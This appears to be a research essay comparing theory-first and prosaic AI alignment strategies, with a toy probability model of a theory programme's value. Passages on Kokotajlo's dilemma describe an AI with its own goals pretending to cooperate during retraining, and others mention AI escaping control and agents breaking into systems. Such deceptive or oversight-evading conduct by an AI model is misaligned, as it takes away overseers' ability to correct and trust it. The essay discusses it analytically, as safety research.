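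On the MIRI view, someone who is confused about a kind of thinking should look for an algorithm that would produce it. Anyone who understands Shannon's backward search, an algorithm for planning in games, can explain why a program using it chose a particular move. Developers usually can't explain a trained network's choices this way. A network may learn to guess well which unproved mathematical statements are true, but its developers still won't know how a reasoner should assign probabilities to such statements. The MIRI researchers found it hard to imagine what besides this kind of understanding could justify confidence that an AI was aligned.

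Safety researchers make up a small fraction of AI researchers, so Christiano didn't expect them to invent a more capable kind of AI than everyone else. He therefore wanted a recipe for aligning whatever methods other developers use.

Christiano also expected most technical problems to have either a solution or a clear reason why no solution exists. For example, when a learner meets data clearly different from its training data, no method can guarantee to pick the right model without further assumptions, because two models can agree on all the training data and disagree about everything else. Christiano proposed to keep looking for recipes until he succeeded or found an obstacle of this kind. Such an obstacle would give people a reason to coordinate.

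Taylor was more optimistic about Christiano's approach than about the alternatives. She thought that if it failed, the likely reason would be that finding one good design is much easier than finding a way to convert every unaligned design into an aligned one. This is an argument for keeping some theory-first research going in parallel.

She also saw how the two approaches could work together. People can learn simple rules of reasoning that stay reliable where nobody can check the answer, as astronomers do when they study distant galaxies. Theorists might find an algorithm that learns such rules safely but far too slowly, and engineers might then train a neural network to do the same quickly. Christiano mostly agreed that this problem called for theory. They therefore disagreed about how much theory to do and where to start, and Christiano's position allowed a role for an algorithm that could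 never compete.

### Does intelligence have a simple core?

Christiano suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, in which case no short theory would capture it. Vanessa Kosoy argued the opposite in a discussion of an early version of the learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy reasoned that if intelligence were many unrelated tricks for surviving in prehistoric environments, people would be unlikely to succeed at very different tasks, such as landing on the moon. A simple general algorithm, which evolution could have stumbled on, would make the moon landing less surprising.

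A critic replied that the brain looks like the kind of collection of tricks that trial and error would produce. Each trick could help with a fairly wide range of tasks without a single algorithm behind them all. Human hands and arms, for instance, are useful for many jobs, though no simple principle explains their anatomy. Kosoy answered that even the body has a simple plan (a spine, jointed limbs and fingers) and that most of the remaining detail only makes it more efficient.

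However, efficiency may decide whether a design can compete. A theory could describe the plan correctly and still produce an agent that loses to one with better details. The success of neural networks is mixed evidence. Similar training methods work for text, images and sound, which suggests that learning has some general principles, but what the networks learn is often complicated and hard to interpret. Another critic of the agenda thought it quite possible that no learning algorithm with strong guarantees can reach human level.

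### Wei Dai's double doubt

Wei Dai expected both sides to fail, Christiano at matching unaligned AI and MIRI at beating it. An AI that respects complicated human values is more complicated than one with a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The extra complexity makes it harder to design, program, maintain and defend. If the AI consults a person about important decisions, for example, an attacker can try to deceive that person.

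Dai also doubted that Christiano would find a clear obstacle. He thought competitive aligned AI was probably possible in principle, so nobody would prove it impossible. He expected it to take more time and money, for many separate, messy reasons. A proof that one alignment method fails would rule out only a tiny fraction of possible designs.

One reply was that the first very capable AI doesn't need to understand everything people value. It could do a few limited tasks that make the world more stable, which would give people time to work out the rest. This AI would be simpler than the one Dai described, but its developers would have to finish it before anyone else finished something more dangerous.

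Dai also worried about bargaining between AIs. He expected AIs to gain power by merging, which would spare them conflict and duplicated work. A safe AI that was allowed to merge only on certain terms might be left out. Someone replied that two equally powerful AIs could pool their resources and toss a coin for control. Dai pointed out that this suits an AI that values resources in direct proportion to their amount, but is terrible for one that cares most about keeping a reasonable minimum, because it has an even chance of ending up with nothing. A cautious agent could therefore lose influence even if it were as fast and clever as its rivals.

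Dai wanted other people to work on ways of reducing the danger that don't require aligned AI to outcompete unaligned AI, but he did not conclude that Christiano and MIRI should stop their work. A funder who accepts his argument has less reason to prefer prosaic alignment to theory, since Dai expected both to produce AI that is too inefficient to compete.

### Kosoy's case for theory

In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy argues that theory is useful even for AI that theorists didn't design. Researchers can measure how existing systems behave and extend the trend, but without a theory they can't know where the trend will break. Behaviour may change abruptly at a larger scale, or developers may switch to a different algorithm. Kosoy compares this with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so scientists can predict the effect of concentrations nobody has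 measured. If they had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, people could argue indefinitely about what caused what.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 gives some support to both sides. In 2023 the company reported that it had accurately predicted the model's final training error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. This didn't require a theory of deep learning. But on a test of judging whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Predicting whether a model will turn against its operators is probably more like predicting its result on that test than predicting its training error.

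Developers can also correct their mistakes by trial and error. Kosoy expects this to work for problems such as jailbreaks, at least well enough for companies to sell their products. It stops working when a single mistake could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to correct it. This argument for theory depends on having a theory that can replace trial and error, and none exists yet for the networks companies now use. UK AISI includes learning theory in its research agenda partly because a model can do well in training and then behave unsafely when the inputs change.

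Kosoy also thinks a safe design must be powerful enough to defend people against dangerous AI built by others, which would require superhuman modelling and planning. So Kosoy doesn't think theorists can ignore the competition. The defender may have advantages, though. For example, if it has ten times as many chips as the attacker, it can use an algorithm that needs ten times as much compute. But Dai thinks attack is generally easier than defence.

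In *AI alignment metastrategy*, Kosoy adds that a theory-first strategy does less damage if it fails. Both strategies need regulation to restrain irresponsible developers. If the regulation fails, researchers who have spent years improving opaque AI may have made those developers more dangerous. A theoretical discovery can also be misused, but usually only after further work to make it practical. Although this point about side effects is fair, a theory-first strategy gives no protection against irresponsible developers, who may finish their AI while the theory is still incomplete.

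### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Comparing theory with prosaic alignment is unfair if only theory has to show that it can compete. In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that prosaic methods have the same problem. He supposed that the most capable AI would combine the best algorithms, training objectives, and data or environments, and that an AI lacking any one of these would be far behind.

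A developer who wants to use debate, for example, has two options. The first is to train an AI from the beginning to win debates in front of human judges. That AI will be less capable than its rivals, because debates aren't the best training for general ability. The second is to train the most capable AI possible and then retrain it to debate. But the initial training might produce an AI with goals of its own, which could pretend to cooperate during the retraining. Kokotajlo concluded that to be competitive, prosaic researchers would have to create a misaligned AI on purpose and then hope to correct it.

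One person replied that language alone might provide enough training for a competitive AI, at least one whose job is to help build the next AI. Another proposed training an agent and a question-answerer together, so that each improvement affects both and the question-answerer always has the agent's knowledge. Someone asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's AI for the video game StarCraft, would have played as well if it had also learned to answer questions. The reply was that it probably would, because putting existing knowledge into words should need only a little extra capacity and training time.

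Kokotajlo softened his claim during the discussion, writing that the dilemma would mostly disappear if the most capable AI turned out to be a text predictor without goals. According to a later update in the comments, things had gone well in practice, models trained only to predict text probably didn't have dangerous goals, and earlier doubts had been reasonable but too strong.

Developers have since gone well beyond text prediction, using reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents, and OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' systems. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, training models to reason made them less safe, and subsequent safety training made them worse at reasoning. Neither case proves that a model had hidden goals, but both resemble Kokotajlo's second option, in which developers first make a system capable and then try to make it safe. Prosaic alignment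 still has a large advantage because its overhead is usually measured in percentages, but its effect on future systems is also uncertain.

### Competitive enough

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people often set the standard for competitiveness too high. *Fully competitive safety* would let a careful developer keep up with even the most reckless one, all the way to the most powerful AI that is physically possible. Carlsmith thinks *adequately competitive safety* is enough, meaning that safety puts careful developers at a small enough disadvantage against their actual rivals that humanity doesn't lose control of AI.

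Carlsmith's earlier *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* allows for AI that runs 10 per cent slower or arrives after some delay, provided people still get its main benefits. He also considers giving up some of those benefits, or getting them from several narrower systems instead of a single superintelligent agent. A safe but less competitive design could therefore be adequate if its owners had a large enough lead, or if the law kept the most reckless developers out.

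If a safe car costs slightly more than an unsafe one, some customers will pay the difference and legislators may require the rest to. But public concern can't produce a safe car if nobody knows how to build one. Similarly, theory that produced an expensive but usable safe AI design would give legislators something to require.

Carlsmith also warns that a solution can come too late. By the time a careful developer has a safe superintelligent AI, a dangerous one may already have escaped, or the careful developer may have too little power compared with more reckless ones. In either case, even a perfect proof wouldn't help.

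Lowering the standard helps prosaic alignment at least as much as it helps theory. The *Notes* point out that an AI has to be safe, but nobody has to prove it. Carlsmith thinks people need good reasons for confidence, though he doesn't think researchers should aim for a proof. He describes going ahead without such reasons as crossing one's fingers. A proof with believable assumptions is one such reason, but careful testing and a good understanding of how the AI was trained might be enough.

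Carlsmith suspects that an AI that answers questions honestly would be enough, if people could use its answers to decide which actions to allow. Bengio and colleagues want something similar from Scientist AI. Theory-first researchers could therefore aim for a reliable adviser instead of an agent that does everything, and they would then have to compete on fewer abilities.

### Is there enough time?

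MIRI spent most of its history on mathematical foundations and then turned to public outreach and policy. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy says MIRI changed course because its leaders believed that very capable AI would arrive too soon for anyone to finish the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares also came to regard their past research as a failure. That is significant because they had argued for theory-first research and had every reason to hope it would work.

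Kosoy disagrees with MIRI's change of direction. If governments succeed in delaying dangerous AI, Kosoy thinks the best use of the extra time is to develop a foundational theory. In the interview, given after the 2023 status report and before the bandit paper of May 2024, Kosoy expected AI that threatened human survival to be several decades away. Since then, Dalrymple, who also wanted more time for mathematical guarantees, has said that a year's worth of leading models all exceeded his expectations.

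The theory still needs a lot of work. Kosoy has proposed an aligned agent that would identify its user as a particular computation running in the world, and infer the user's values from their thinking as well as their behaviour. Kosoy hopes that people will eventually build a superintelligent AI on a later version of this idea, but only after the theory is much more developed and its assumptions have been checked thoroughly. The frugal universal prior is also unfinished. Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two could reduce the risk substantially. That might be enough time to improve existing safety methods, but at the speed of past theoretical work, it is unlikely to be enough to develop a new foundation.

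AI could speed up the theory. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith argues that people should first automate the safety research they can check by experiment or formal methods. They could then use the results to safely automate conceptual research, where it is harder to tell whether an answer is right. He thinks the plan has a real chance of success but could fail at several points.

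Proof checkers can verify only part of theory-first research. They can confirm a theorem about how quickly an algorithm learns in some class of environments, but not that the class resembles the real world or that a formal definition of "aligned" captures what people meant by the word.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a theory would take people 20 years, half of it on proofs and half on definitions and assumptions. If AI makes the proofs ten times faster but speeds up nothing else, the theory still takes 11 years. If AI also doubles the speed of work on definitions and assumptions, the theory takes six. Now suppose dangerous AI would otherwise be ten years away, but AI makes the research leading to it three times faster. Dangerous AI then arrives in a little over three years, before the theory is finished in either case.

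In the discussion under *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith concedes that capabilities research may well be easier to automate than alignment research. He therefore thinks developers must be able to hold back even if automation works. A commenter adds that even ordinary science depends more on conceptual work than Carlsmith allows. The commenter looked up how long various neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found very different figures. More measurements don't help with such a disagreement until someone works out whether the existing ones measured the same thing.

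If AI also becomes good at conceptual work, it might make today's theorists redundant. Many AI systems could then do in a few weeks what would take a few people several years. That is a reason to spend the money now on making those systems trustworthy, which is mostly a prosaic problem. But someone would still have to decide which problems to give them and judge whether their definitions made sense. People with years of experience in the theory would be better prepared to do that, and a theory with clear definitions would let them check more of the AI's work by machine. Human theorists may therefore be most useful for formulating problems precisely, even if they never solve them.

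### A model with invented numbers

We can combine these arguments in a simple model, using invented numbers, to find out which numbers matter. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a theory-first programme finishes its theory in time. If it does, there is a 10 per cent chance that its design can compete. If the design can't compete, there is a 20 per cent chance that governments and companies coordinate well enough for people to use it anyway. If that fails too, there is a 25 per cent chance that the theory still helps make other AI systems safer through one of Kosoy's other routes.

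Out of 1,000 such programmes, 200 would finish in time, and 20 of those would produce a competitive design. Of the other 180, 36 would succeed through coordination. Of the remaining 144, 36 would succeed because their theory helped other systems. That makes 92 successes, or 9.2 per cent.

Now suppose the design can never compete. Of the 200 finished theories, 40 would still succeed through coordination, and 40 of the other 160 would help other systems, for a total of 80 successes, or 8.0 per cent. The programme loses only about an eighth of its value, because most of its successes did not depend on the design competing. Finishing on time matters much more, since raising the chance of being ready from 20 to 23 per cent would make up the whole loss.

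The following table changes one or two of the assumptions at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chance of success | If the design can never compete | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 8.0% | 13% |
| Theory ready in time: 2% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 13% |
| No coordination | 6.5% | 5.0% | 23% |
| No help to other systems | 5.6% | 4.0% | 29% |
| Design competes: 50% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 43% |
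| No coordination and no help to other systems | 2.0% | 0% | 100% |

Competitiveness becomes decisive when theory can't help in any other way. In the original example, a finished theory whose design can't compete still has a 40 per cent chance of being useful. If that figure fell to about 9 per cent, half of the programme's value would depend on competing. So someone should care a great deal about whether the design can win if they expect no coordination and think we can't learn anything about neural networks from proofs about ideal agents. Cohen and colleagues' work on the training penalty is some evidence against the second belief, since they used theory to identify a weakness in a method that companies use.

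The model counts every success equally, which overstates the value of theory. Helping to improve someone else's AI is probably worth less than having a proven design in use. If it is worth a fifth as much, the total falls from 9.2 to 6.3 per cent, and the programme loses about a quarter of its value if its designs can never compete. The model also leaves out harm. If one finished theory in ten did as much damage by speeding up dangerous AI as a success does good, the total would fall by two percentage points, which is more than the programme loses if its designs can never compete.

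Treating the chances as independent, however, understates the value of theory. Governments that coordinate well enough to let people use a slow design would probably also slow down its rivals, which would give theorists more time. Suppose the theory is ready in half of the worlds with coordination and in an eighth of the worlds without it. The average is still 20 per cent, but the total rises to about 13.3 per cent, or 12.5 per cent if the design can never compete. On these numbers, MIRI's policy work and Kosoy's theory each make the other more valuable.

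A funder also has to compare the total with what the same money would achieve elsewhere. In the original example, the design's chance of competing would change the decision only if prosaic research offered between an 8.0 and a 9.2 per cent chance of an equally good result. At 5 per cent, theory would be the better choice regardless, and at 15 per cent prosaic research would be.
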